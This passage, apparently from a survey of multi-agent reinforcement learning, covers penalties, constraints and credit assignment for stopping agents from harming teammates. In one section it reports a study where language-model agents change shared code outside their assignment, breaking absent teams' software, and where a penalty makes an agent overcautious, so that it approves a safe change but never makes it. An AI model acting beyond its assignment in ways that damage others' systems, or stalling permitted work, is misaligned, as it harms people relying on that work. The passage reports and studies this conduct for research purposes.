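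Rivera, Staley and Llorens (2022), in *Learning multi-agent cooperation*, used TanksWorld to test whether a penalty works better when it grows during training. The penalty applied to damaging or destroying an ally or a neutral tank. In one group, its weight rose from 0 to 0.3 in increments of 0.05, spaced evenly over four million training steps. In the other, the weight was 0.3 from the start. In both groups, a single policy controlled all five tanks on the learning team and trained against four kinds of opponent: motionless, random, passive and aggressive.

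The team with the full penalty from the start levelled off at a score just below 0, and the team with the growing penalty scored higher. Rivera and colleagues concluded that the early penalty had inhibited exploration, meaning the tanks stopped trying actions they needed to learn about.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an untrained tank fires more or less at random, and 5% of its shots destroy an enemy, for a reward of 1, while 20% destroy an ally or a neutral tank. With a penalty of 0.3, the average shot loses 0.01, so the tank does better by never firing, and then it never learns to aim. With a penalty of 0.05, the average shot gains 0.04, so the tank keeps practising. Once 30% of its shots destroy an enemy and only 5% destroy an ally or a neutral tank, the average shot gains 0.285 even with the 0.3 penalty. A final score just below 0 fits this explanation, since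 a team that hardly fires scores about 0, but confirming it would require a count of shots.

The published score combines performance and safety, so it does not show whether the growing penalty saved any allies. If killing an enemy earns 1 point and killing an ally subtracts 0.3, a team that kills three enemies and two allies scores 2.4, while a team that kills one enemy and no allies scores 1. The growing penalty could therefore have raised both the score and the number of allies killed. TanksWorld records allied kills separately, but the paper does not report them, and neither does *The AI Arena* (Staley, Rivera and Llorens, 2021), an earlier account of the same experiment.

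The experiment also did not test how the tanks would treat an unfamiliar teammate. TanksWorld can replace some teammates with policies that imitate recorded human play, but here every teammate was a copy of the same policy.

A harsh penalty from the start can work better in other tasks. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones that learn to catch a fleeing drone in a net. The pursuers were slower to learn to spread out when the penalties for colliding with each other were mild, so the researchers ended the episode after any such collision and added a large penalty. They kept a mild penalty for bumping into the target, so that the pursuers could gradually learn to avoid this while still chasing. A harsh penalty may work better here than in TanksWorld because keeping away from teammates helps drones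 surround a target, whereas a tank has to fire its gun to score at all.

### Capping the harm instead

To choose a penalty, a designer has to decide how much reward an ally's life is worth. Constrained training replaces this with a limit on harm, such as one dead ally in every twenty games. If $J_R$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is its expected harm and $d$ is the cap, the problem becomes

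$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The usual method introduces a multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a penalty that the algorithm adjusts by itself. The agents learn to maximize $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$, and after each round of play the algorithm updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while harm is above the cap and falls, though never below zero, while harm is under it.

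In this version of the two-bomb example, the agent gets the team reward, the cap is 0.1 dead allies per exchange and $\eta = 0.05$. At first $\lambda$ is 0 and the agent lays only risky bombs, which kill 0.3 allies per exchange, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.01 per update and reaches 0.2 after 20 updates. Above 0.2, the careful bomb is better, but if the agent lays only careful bombs, harm drops below the cap and $\lambda$ falls again. These effects balance when the agent lays the risky bomb a third of the time and kills 0.1 allies per exchange, the most the cap allows. A cap of zero allows no harm, but then $\lambda$ can never fall, so one unlucky stretch of training can leave the penalty too high for good.

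*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) gives this method a theoretical basis for a single agent. It proves that, for a broad class of policies, solving for the multiplier solves the original problem exactly. With fixed penalty weights, the best policy depends on the weights chosen.

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extended constrained training to teams. In MAPPO-Lagrangian, one of its two algorithms, the agents first play with their current policies and record rewards and costs. The algorithm then estimates how much more reward each action brings than the agent's average action in the same situation (its reward advantage) and how much more cost (its cost advantage). It subtracts the cost advantage, weighted by a multiplier $\lambda$, from the reward advantage and makes actions with a positive result more likely. The agents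 update their policies one after another, each taking account of the earlier updates, with a limit on how far each policy can change. The algorithm also adjusts the multipliers during training.

Gu and colleagues tested MAPPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that limits safety costs, on simulated robots in which different agents controlled different body parts. Crashing into danger zones incurred a cost. The algorithm started out unsafe but quickly brought costs to almost zero, while three algorithms without constraints kept exceeding the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian never earned more reward than HAPPO, one of those three.

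A safety constraint can greatly reduce reward. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) compared MAPPO-Lagrangian with its unconstrained version, MAPPO, on six tasks in which simulated robots had a speed limit. The constraint cut the cost from hundreds to below 1 on five tasks and from 159 to 21 on the sixth. It also cut the reward by 43% to 72%, although some loss was unavoidable because the robots earned reward for speed and had to slow down.

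None of these costs measures harm to a teammate. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer, because its cost is the number of pairs of agents that overlap at each step. According to the paper, the meaning of this number depends on the size of the team. A team of 3 has 3 pairs and a team of 10 has 45, so 0.05 collisions per step is a rate of 1.7% per pair in the small team and 0.1% in the large one. The same cap may therefore be lenient for three agents and very strict for ten.

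A shared cap can also fail because every agent receives the same penalty. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, studied three agents that push a package to a goal without letting it touch an obstacle. To steer around the obstacle, one agent may have to push sideways while the others keep pushing forward. If all three receive the same penalty for a collision, their corrections conflict and the package gets stuck. SafeDiSTL uses the simulator's equations to calculate how strongly each agent's action affected the violation and divides the penalty in proportion. The table shows the results with one obstacle, averaged over six training runs.

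| Method | Reached the goal | Avoided the obstacle | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no constraint) | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

MAPPO-Lagrangian cut the team's deliveries by more than half without increasing the number of safe ones. SafeDiSTL made about five times as many safe deliveries, but its rate fell to 3.5% with three obstacles. It also ignores direction when it divides the penalty among agents, so an agent that pulled the package away from the obstacle can be penalized as much as one that pushed it in. The next section describes better ways to assign blame.

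A cap limits average harm to the partners met in training. In the bomb example, the agent learned to lay a risky bomb a third of the time, with a partner that died in 30% of those cases. If a new partner dies in half of those cases, the agent kills an average of 0.17 allies per exchange, well above the cap of 0.1. The multiplier no longer adjusts to correct this because training is over.

### Too much caution

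A penalty on a risky action makes doing nothing more attractive. Lee and colleagues note that a reward of −1 for losing a battle in TABX often led agents to avoid combat altogether. They responded by counting a battle as a loss if the teams had equal health when time ran out. Penalties for friendly fire can have a similar effect. When *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extended the penalty to the victim, draws became more common.

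Researchers usually find the right weight by trial and error. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes racing drones for flying close to their opponents. Higher weights made the drones slower but less likely to crash. At the chosen weight of 0.01, they completed just over 89% of their races. A similar test in a team game would need to compare harm to allies with the team's results at several weights, which none of the experiments in this section did.

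The same penalty weight can also have very different effects on different learning algorithms. In *Coordination Matters* (2026), five agents share out twelve tasks on a grid, and an agent that loses a conflict over a task has to wait, which is a mild form of harm. A penalty of 1 for each agent that lost a conflict reduced conflicts by 22.4% under one algorithm, 11.7% under another and 3.8% when each agent learned independently. The task score changed by less than 0.4% in every case, so the score alone would not have revealed the improvement.

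### Harms that the penalty leaves out

A penalty covers only the harms its designer lists. An agent that loses reward for shooting an ally can still abandon the ally or block its escape without penalty.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game*, trained one to three wheeled robots to hunt a single enemy robot with lasers. A robot loses 10 points of reward whenever a teammate enters its shooting zone, whether or not the laser hits, which gives it many more chances to learn than a penalty for hits alone. It also loses 10 points for hitting an obstacle or the edge of the arena. Li and Zhao also want the robots to avoid colliding with one another, but the reward has no separate term for this, so these collisions are penalized only if the simulator treats other robots as obstacles.

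The policy controls only how the robot moves and turns. The laser fires automatically when the enemy is close enough and near the centre of the camera image, even if a teammate is in the way. The penalty can therefore teach a robot where to stand and point, but it can't teach the robot to hold its fire.

The robots learn in two stages. A teacher policy trains in simulation, where it receives the penalties and the exact position of everything nearby. A student policy, which gets only camera images, then learns to copy the teacher's movements. The student never receives a penalty, so its ability to avoid teammates depends on how well it imitates the teacher.

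The student avoided obstacles less well than the teacher it copied. In simulation, the teacher hit the enemy 48.6 times per episode, counting only hits that lasted 15 camera frames, and ran into obstacles in 10% of trials. The student scored 38.4 hits and ran into obstacles in 36% of trials. It still did better than the best conventional system that relied on the robots' own cameras, which scored 33.0 hits and had collisions in 42% of trials. The student may also have been worse than the teacher at avoiding teammates, but Li and Zhao do not report how often the robots hit an ally or had one in their shooting zone.

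### A penalty for language-model agents

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, measured both the harm a penalty prevented and the help it discouraged. They gave two language-model agents separate programming tasks in the same code repository. One agent needed a change to a file that the other owned. Such changes were supposed to go through a reviewer, but the reviewer had stopped responding. The owner could still make the change, although nobody had told it to help and it earned nothing for doing so.

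Each task used to test the penalty had an obvious change that would break an absent team's software, and a safe alternative. In one task, an agent needed a higher limit on page size. Raising the shared limit would have changed it for everyone, but the agent could add a separate limit for its own service without harming anyone.

The agents normally earned 10 points for each test their own work passed. With the penalty, both agents also lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed, and they saw a running record of these losses. The penalty was part of their written instructions and feedback, and their model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, received no further training. The share of favours that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks in which the owner did a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%.

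Multiplying these figures gives the rates per task. Harmful favours fell from 34% of tasks to 17%, while safe favours rose from about 44% to 54%. The penalty made the agents more useful as well as less harmful, though it also made them too cautious in some cases. In one matched pair of runs, the owner made a safe change when there was no penalty, but with the penalty it approved the same change and never made it.

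The owner gained no points from a favour, so according to the threshold formula any penalty above zero should have stopped harmful favours. Many remained, which suggests that the agents often failed to foresee the damage. A larger penalty might not have helped them much to foresee it.

Choudhury and colleagues also tried telling the agents which of the absent teams' tests had failed and which changes were responsible, without deducting points. The share of favours that caused harm fell to 20.7%, and the agents did favours in 87% of tasks. Harmful favours made up about 18% of tasks, almost the same as with the penalty, and safe ones about 69%. The agents helped each other more than they did with the penalty.

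## Working out which agent caused the harm

A penalty for harming an ally trains the right behavior only if the agent that did the harm receives it. That agent is hard to identify in Pommerman. A bomb goes off ten steps after an agent lays it, another player may have kicked it before then, and the players often can't see whose it was. *Pow-Wow* (2020), a study of communication between Pommerman teammates, describes chains of bombs laid by two players as especially destructive. If an agent's bomb sets off its teammate's bomb and the second blast kills the teammate, a tally that attributes each death to the owner of the bomb will count this one as a suicide.

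When Gao and colleagues trained Skynet, an agent lost 0.5 whenever its teammate died, whoever was responsible. They acknowledged that this reward did not clearly separate the agents' contributions. Such a penalty can still teach an agent to be careful, but slowly. Suppose enemies kill the teammate in 30% of games, and the agent's careless habit raises the death rate to 33%. After 1,000 games with the habit and 1,000 without it, the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points, while the effect is only three.

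*Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoided the problem by making the teammate blow itself up at the start of every training game. The agent then faced two opponents alone and received −1 if both survived, 0.5 if one did and 1 if neither did. With no teammate left, the result could be credited to the agent alone, but the agent also could not learn to avoid harming a teammate.

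Credit assignment means working out how much each agent's action contributed to an outcome.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward compares what happened with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. Let $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ be the team's reward when the agents take joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. To find agent $i$'s share, the algorithm replaces its action with a default $c_i$, such as standing still, and leaves its teammates' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ unchanged:

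$$D_i = R(s,\mathbf{a}) - R(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i))$$

The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ did, so any change of action that raises $D_i$ also raises the team's reward, as *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) points out. If $R$ is whether an ally survives, the difference reward is the earlier measure of harm with its sign reversed, and we again have to choose a baseline.

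Difference rewards do not make an agent value its ally more. In the example of the two bombs, standing still gives an expected team reward of 0, so the risky bomb has a difference reward of 0.30 and the careful one 0.24, and the agent still prefers the risky bomb. Better credit assignment only helps it learn sooner which actions earn the most team reward. The designer can also apply the difference to a penalty for dead allies, which then penalises an agent only for deaths it could have prevented.

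Difference rewards can also fail when harm is delayed. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm called Dr.Reinforce, which calculates a difference reward at every step and adds them up over the episode. It subtracts the average reward over the actions the agent might have taken, instead of using a fixed default. In Pommerman, an agent trained this way would learn nothing from killing an ally with a bomb, because the difference would be 0 both when it lays the bomb and when the ally dies. When the agent lays the bomb, the team's reward is 0 whatever the agent does. When the bomb kills the ally, the agent's current action no longer affects the reward.

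The bomb is a counterexample to the proof Castellini and colleagues offer that the subtraction leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. The proof assumes that the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's action at the step in question. This is true of the reward at that step, but the term also includes rewards in later states, and the action affects which states those are.

To detect the harm caused by the bomb, a simulator has to go back to the step when the agent laid it, substitute another action and run the game past the explosion. Both versions should use the same random events, or differences in luck will hide the effect of the action. Moghaddasi measured how much this matters in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), using a simulation where eight hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft fight a spreading fire. Using separate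 random events for the two versions made the variance of the credit 934 times larger. Almost half of the credit values were then negative, although fighting the fire could never make it worse.

Moghaddasi trained teams on several kinds of reward, with eight runs for each. The score is the average time a cell of the map spent burning, with each cell's time capped. Lower scores are better.

| What each agent learned from | Burn score |
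|---|---|
| The team's shared reward | 26.6% |
| Number of cells it treated at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Exact difference reward, from replaying one step | 20.9% |
| Credit estimated by a neural network | 27.0% |

One-step replays work here because water acts on a fire immediately. They give a firebreak no credit for the spread it stops later, so Moghaddasi suggests longer replays. The experiment also did not measure harm to teammates. Its rules don't let aircraft drop water when a ground crew is within one cell, which prevents the most obvious way an agent could harm a teammate.

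### COMA

Many games can't be rewound, and replaying an episode for every agent is expensive. Foerster and colleagues' method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), replaces the replays with predictions. During training, a network called a critic sees the full state and every agent's action, and learns to predict the team's return, $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$. To assess agent $i$, the algorithm feeds the critic the teammates' actions and reads off a prediction for each action that $i$ could have taken. It averages these predictions, weighting each by the probability $\pi_i$ that the agent would take that action given what it had observed, $h_i$. It then subtracts the average from the prediction for the action that the agent did take:

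$$A_i = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid h_i)\, Q(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a'))$$

The result is the counterfactual advantage. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because $Q$ covers the rest of the episode, COMA can in principle penalize an agent for a harmful bomb at the moment the agent lays it. The subtracted average depends only on the current state and the teammates' current actions, so in COMA subtracting it leaves the average direction of learning unchanged.

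COMA's advantage is a poor measure of how much harm an action did, because it compares the action's predicted return with the average for the agent's current policy. Suppose an agent near its teammate can lay a bomb, with a predicted return of −0.4, or wait, with a predicted return of 0.2. If it does each half the time, the average is −0.1 and the bomb's advantage is −0.3. If it lays the bomb 95% of the time, the average drops to −0.37 and the bomb's advantage is only −0.03, though the teammate is in just as much danger. Waiting then has an advantage of 0.57, so the agent still learns in the right direction when it waits.

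Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in four StarCraft battles, where it won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of games. A version with the same kind of critic but a different baseline won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. Units could attack only enemies, and damage to the team counted half as much in the reward as damage to the enemy. The results show that counterfactual credit helps a team win, but not whether it makes agents safer for their allies.

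Moghaddasi's experiment raises doubts about the critic itself. The estimated credit in the last row of the table came from a critic like COMA's, and it was no better than the shared reward. Part of the problem was that half of the policies got stuck during training, but removing the limit that had let them get stuck did not help. The four critics examined predicted the team's return well, explaining over 90% of its variation, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large, and up to 42 times too large in a more precise comparison with more replays. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft.

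A critic can predict returns well while misestimating the value of actions, because returns vary mostly with the state of the fire, which one agent's choice does little to change. Moghaddasi checked 64 cases for each critic. In 19 to 47 of them, all 20 actions led to the same return in every replay, yet the critic gave the actions different values. In Pommerman, a similar critic might attribute a death to an agent that could not have prevented it.

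The critic is also trained on little data about actions an agent rarely takes, and every comparison depends on such actions. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) likewise links the accuracy of an agent's credit to how well the critic has learned the value of the default action.

### Value decomposition

Value decomposition learns each agent's contribution without any explicit comparison. Each agent has its own network, which gives a value $Q_i$ to each of its actions, and the algorithm trains these networks together so that their combined output predicts the team's return. Value-Decomposition Networks (VDN) simply add the values:

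$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i Q_i$$

*QMIX* (2018) lets another network combine them in more complicated ways, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the total:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

This constraint lets each agent pick its own highest-valued action during play and guarantees that the combined choices have the highest predicted total. But it also prevents QMIX from exactly representing games in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. Some harm to allies takes this form, because two actions that are each safe alone can be deadly together.

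Suppose two agents can each throw a grenade into a room where an ally is sheltering at the back. One grenade clears out the enemies and earns the team a reward of 4. Two grenades bring down the roof and kill the ally, for a reward of −12. The agents choose at the same time, and early in training each throws 5% of the time, so both throw in only one game in 400. The table shows each method's closest possible fit to these games.

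| | True reward | VDN's best fit | QMIX's best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither throws | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| One throws | 4 | 3.05 | 3.6 |
| Both throw | −12 | 6.05 | 3.6 |

Throwing looks better than holding back under both methods, so both agents throw and the ally dies. The estimates then fall as the deaths accumulate, and the agents may go back to holding their grenades until throwing looks better again. The constraints don't let the agents represent the rule they need, which is to throw only if the other doesn't. Taking turns makes the problem easier because the second agent can see what the first has done. In Pommerman, agents that are near enough can see a bomb on the next step, so the problem mainly affects bombs laid at the same time or out of view.

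The constraints can also make a team too cautious. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which two agents earn 12 if both choose action A, lose 12 if only one does, and otherwise earn 0. QMIX predicted −12 for the best outcome, and its agents chose actions that earned 0 instead. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) describes the same kind of error in a similar game.

Hu and colleagues then removed QMIX's constraint and changed how it updates its predictions, and the new version learned the correct rewards. They also proved that in one-step games, if agents mostly choose the actions they currently rate highest, solutions in which their separate choices miss the best joint action are unstable. Their larger tests used StarCraft and football, where agents cannot attack their teammates.

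### Two bombs, or one bomb and a kick

It isn't obvious how to divide the blame between two agents, even with perfect information about what would have happened if they had acted differently. Suppose an ally's death counts as −1. In one case, two agents each lay a bomb next to the ally, and either bomb alone would have killed it. In another, one agent lays a bomb at a safe distance and a second agent kicks it towards the ally, so the death requires both actions.

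With two bombs, removing either agent's bomb alone changes nothing, so each agent's difference reward is 0 and neither is blamed. With the kicked bomb, changing either agent's action saves the ally, so each gets −1 and the total blame is twice the harm.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, gives a different answer. It adds the agents' actions one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each agent the average change that its action makes. If $v$ is the outcome when only certain agents act, agent 1's share in a pair is

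$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

With two bombs, each agent's share is half of −1 plus half of 0. With the kicked bomb, it is half of 0 plus half of −1. Each agent gets −½ in both cases, and the shares add up to the harm.

| | Two bombs | Bomb and kick |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome if only agent 1 acts | −1 | 0 |
| Outcome if only agent 2 acts | −1 | 0 |
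| Outcome if both act | −1 | −1 |
| Difference reward for each agent | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley value for each agent | −½ | −½ |

Agents would learn different behavior under these two rules. Suppose each of the two bombs also destroys a wall, which is worth 0.3 to the team. Under difference rewards, each agent gets 0.3 for its bomb and keeps laying it, even though the team's total is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. An agent learns to stop only if, more than 30% of the time, its partner doesn't lay the other bomb. Under the Shapley value, each agent gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so both stop and the ally lives.

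The Shapley value does worse than the difference reward with the kicked bomb. Suppose the kick also clears a path worth 0.7 to the team. The kicker's difference reward is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which equals the kick's net effect on the team, so the agent learns not to kick. Its Shapley value is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so it learns to kick and the ally dies. Splitting the harm fairly can leave each agent with a penalty too small to deter it.

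A method that predicts future returns, as COMA does, would blame each agent for how much its action lowered the expected outcome at the time. Suppose the second agent kicks such bombs 10% of the time. Laying one then lowers the expected outcome by 0.1, which is the first agent's share of the blame if it rarely lays bombs there. If the second agent does kick the bomb, the outcome falls from an expected −0.1 to −1, so the second agent's share is 0.9. This seems sensible, because the second agent could see the bomb and the ally, while the first could only guess that someone might kick the bomb.

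Calculating an exact Shapley value requires the outcome for every combination of agents. There are 4 combinations for 2 agents and over 33 million for 25. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) estimates the values from sampled alternatives and treats actions at different times, rather than different agents, as the players. In Pommerman, this method could divide the blame for a death between laying a bomb and later blocking the way out. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses the related problem of assigning responsibility to individual agents when outcomes depend partly on chance.

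Agents that abandon an ally can escape blame, as in the case of the second bomb. If saving an ally takes two helpers and neither comes, each has a difference reward of 0, because one helper would not have been enough. Moghaddasi describes D++, a method built for tasks of this kind. It adds imaginary copies of an agent and measures how the team's score changes, so an agent that comes to help alone can still earn credit.

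### When the partner's mistake causes the accident

The Apprentice Firemen Game, from *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows how a partner's random choices can make an action seem worse than it is. In this game, debris from one agent's explosive can hit a partner who holds an extinguisher. Both agents receive the same reward, which depends on the equipment each chose.

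| Agent 1's choice | Partner has explosive | Partner has extinguisher | Partner has blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |
| Extinguisher | −1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Blanket | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The agents do best when both use explosives. But if the partner chooses at random, as it does early in training, agent 1 earns an average of −0.07 with an explosive, 0.03 with an extinguisher and 0.13 with a blanket. Both agents therefore start to favour blankets. From there they can improve by switching to extinguishers one after the other, but then they get stuck, because an agent that tries an explosive on its own sends debris into its partner.

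Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, who designed the game, proposed a method that discards such accidents. Each agent keeps a range of acceptable total rewards for each type of equipment. The top of the range is the best total the agent has received with that equipment. The bottom starts at the same level and falls slowly, but only after episodes with totals close to the best. The agent stores an episode in memory only if its total reward is above the bottom of the range and no more than one standard deviation below the recent average for that equipment. It learns only from stored episodes, so a −1 caused by a partner's experiment doesn't count against the explosive.

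The researchers trained the agents 30 times in each setting. In one layout, the agents could watch each other choose, and in another they chose out of sight. The new method usually ended with both agents using explosives, even when rewards were partly random and civilians wandered into the agents' way. It fell short of this in a couple of runs where the agents chose out of sight and every reward was random. Methods that only gave less weight to bad results early in training were less reliable.

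This method works well for finding the best joint plan but teaches little caution, because the agents discard nearly every episode in which debris hits someone. They therefore have little chance to learn that an explosive is dangerous to a partner with an extinguisher. This gap in their learning causes no harm as long as the partner always brings an explosive too. One of the main published measures also leaves out every episode that paired an explosive with an extinguisher, so readers can't use it to tell how often these accidents still happened.

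### Blame for side effects

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) deals with harm that agents cause only in combination. In one example, a warehouse robot carrying a large shelf down a narrow corridor does no harm by itself, but several doing so at once block the way for human workers.

In the formal model, each robot has a task that it can complete independently of the others, and a joint penalty $R_N(s)$ depends on the state of the whole team. The task always takes priority, so a robot reduces side effects only by choosing among plans that complete its task about equally well. The robots first plan without considering side effects. A central monitor then calculates the joint penalty for their combined plans, and an algorithm called RECON divides the penalty among the robots. Finally, each robot plans again with its share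 of the penalty.

To find a robot's share, RECON looks at what that robot could have changed, such as the size of the shelf it was carrying, and finds the lowest joint penalty it could have achieved. It compares this with the actual penalty:

$$b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(R_N^* + \epsilon + R_N(s) - \min_{s'} R_N(s')\Bigr), \qquad B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R_N(s)$$

Here $R_N^*$ is the largest possible joint penalty, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $B_i$ is the robot's final share.

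This formula gives each agent half the blame in both the case of the two bombs and the case of the kicked bomb, just as the Shapley value does. But it also assigns some blame to bystanders. If a third teammate is on the far side of the board, the formula gives that teammate a third of the blame in the case of the two bombs, the same as each bomber. In the case of the kicked bomb, it gives the bystander 0.2 and the other two agents 0.4 each. Both the Shapley value and the difference reward would give the bystander 0. The formula differs because the term $R_N^*$ raises every agent's score by the same amount, whether or not the agent had any influence.

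RECON still worked well in the published tests, which covered simulated warehouses, a version of Overcooked in which robots should keep food away from garbage bins, and underwater robots that can damage coral when several carry chemical samples near it. RECON and its variants reduced the joint penalty more than the other methods did, even when only half of the robots changed their plans. The table also shows how often two real robots were in a state that caused side effects during a test.

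| Method | States with side effects |
|---|---|
| Plans that ignore side effects | 40.3% |
| Adapted difference reward | 38.9% |
| Reward that mixes the robot's own task with care for side effects | 46.8% |
| RECON, extended to unfamiliar states | 10.3% |

The comparison may be unfair to difference rewards. According to the published formula, the adapted version compared the actual penalty with the worst penalty a robot could have caused, rather than with the penalty under a default action. The tests also measured harm to coral, kitchens and human workers' access, not to teammates.

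*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* counts friendly kills, and its simulator penalizes the plane that fired. That rule is enough when one shot destroys one plane, but it would not settle who was to blame in Pommerman when one agent places a bomb and another kicks it. Gao and colleagues suggested trying difference rewards in Pommerman, where delayed blasts and kicks would test them properly, but left this for future work.

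### Credit with unfamiliar partners

Every method here judges an agent's action by what happened, or would have happened, with particular teammates. In the two-bomb case, an agent whose partner always lays the second bomb gets a difference reward of 0 and learns nothing from the ally's death. If it then joins a partner that never lays that bomb, its bomb alone kills the ally. An agent whose partners never kick bombs learns that a bomb far from the ally is safe, and it may lay one beside a new partner who kicks it into the ally.

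A learned critic doesn't solve this, because it learns only from the behavior in its training data. Moghaddasi proves that a critic can perfectly fit the returns of the actions agents took and still assign any value to the actions they didn't take. The same reasoning applies to teammates' actions, so if no partner kicked a bomb in training, the data doesn't constrain the value the critic predicts for a kick.

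Rustagi and Saisubramanian acknowledge a similar weakness in RECON. Its penalties apply to the robots' initial combined plans, so new side effects can appear once the robots change those plans. The researchers trained a model to predict each robot's penalty in unfamiliar situations, which helped in their tests, but those situations still involved the same team of robots and the same kinds of side effect.

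Palmer and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs, drawing them from 20 pairs trained in a simplified version of the layout where agents can see each other choose. In the original pairs, one agent (the follower) often waited to see what the other (the leader) picked up. The researchers matched leaders that usually chose explosives with followers that were used to extinguishers, and the reverse. Only half of the followers changed their choice to suit the new leader. The rest kept to the choice they had learned, which in this game means that debris hits whichever agent is holding the extinguisher. Palmer and colleagues could not explain why only some agents had learned to adapt.

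## Predicting what a teammate will do

Credit assignment changes an agent's habits during training, but during play the agent has to judge an action before seeing its effects. To lay a bomb safely in Pommerman, for example, it has to predict where its teammate will be ten steps later, when the bomb explodes.

A teammate model is a learned prediction of an ally's actions, goals or strategy. Researchers have more often applied the same methods to enemies, a practice they call opponent modelling.

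### Looking ten steps ahead

Suppose an agent is considering action $a$, and $B(a)$ is the set of cells that the resulting flames will reach. Leaving aside the second step for which flames burn, the chance that the action kills the ally is

$$q(a) = \sum_{c \in B(a)} P(x_{t+10} = c \mid a)$$

where $x_{t+10}$ is the ally's position ten steps from now. The forecast has to take the action itself into account, because a teammate that sees the bomb will usually walk away from it. A forecast of where the ally would have gone without the bomb overstates the danger in the open, and understates it in a dead end where the bomb blocks the only exit.

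If a model predicts each move correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets ten moves in a row right only 35% of the time. Many of these errors are harmless, since the ally's exact position doesn't matter as long as it is outside the flames.

Checking every possible future would take far too long. *Know your Enemy* (Weil, Meuser and colleagues, 2023) calculates that four players with six actions each can produce about $1.34 \times 10^{31}$ sequences in ten steps, and Pommerman allows 100 milliseconds per move. In the simpler of the paper's two methods, a model picks a single action for every other player in each position. The agent then searches only its own actions, which leaves about 60 million sequences, and a neural network guides the search towards the promising ones. In games where all four players fought each other, this search took 35 milliseconds and looked about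 18 steps ahead on average, far enough to include a new bomb's explosion. Its reliability depends on how well the model predicts the other players.

### Prediction as an extra training task

Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019), in *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started with A3C, a standard algorithm whose network produces a policy and an estimate of future reward. They added an output that predicts another agent's next action. With one other agent, the network learns by reducing

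$$L = L_{\text{A3C}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log \hat p_j$$

where $L_{\text{A3C}}$ is the usual training loss and $\hat p_j$ is the probability that the network gave to the action the other agent actually took at step $j$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the prediction matters.

In the first of two designs, all the outputs share the same earlier layers. The policy never receives the prediction, but it can use whatever the network has learned for making that prediction. In the second design, one part of the network specialises in modelling the other agent, and its internal features feed directly into the policy.

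In one test, two teammates had to grasp an object from either side and carry it to a goal by moving in the same direction. The partner either moved partly at random or preferred a particular path. In the long run, agents that learned to predict their partner earned more reward than plain A3C agents and learned more steadily. They played with the same kind of partner they had trained with, and neither teammate could injure the other.

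The Pommerman test had only two players on a small, fully visible board, so the model predicted the actions of an enemy, not a teammate. Both designs clearly outperformed plain A3C against the standard rule-based agent. They learned to block the enemy's moves to keep it in the path of the flames, a strategy that plain A3C never found. Prediction helped these agents deliberately kill an enemy in much the same way that the agent in the earlier corridor example accidentally killed its teammate.

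### Relevance graphs

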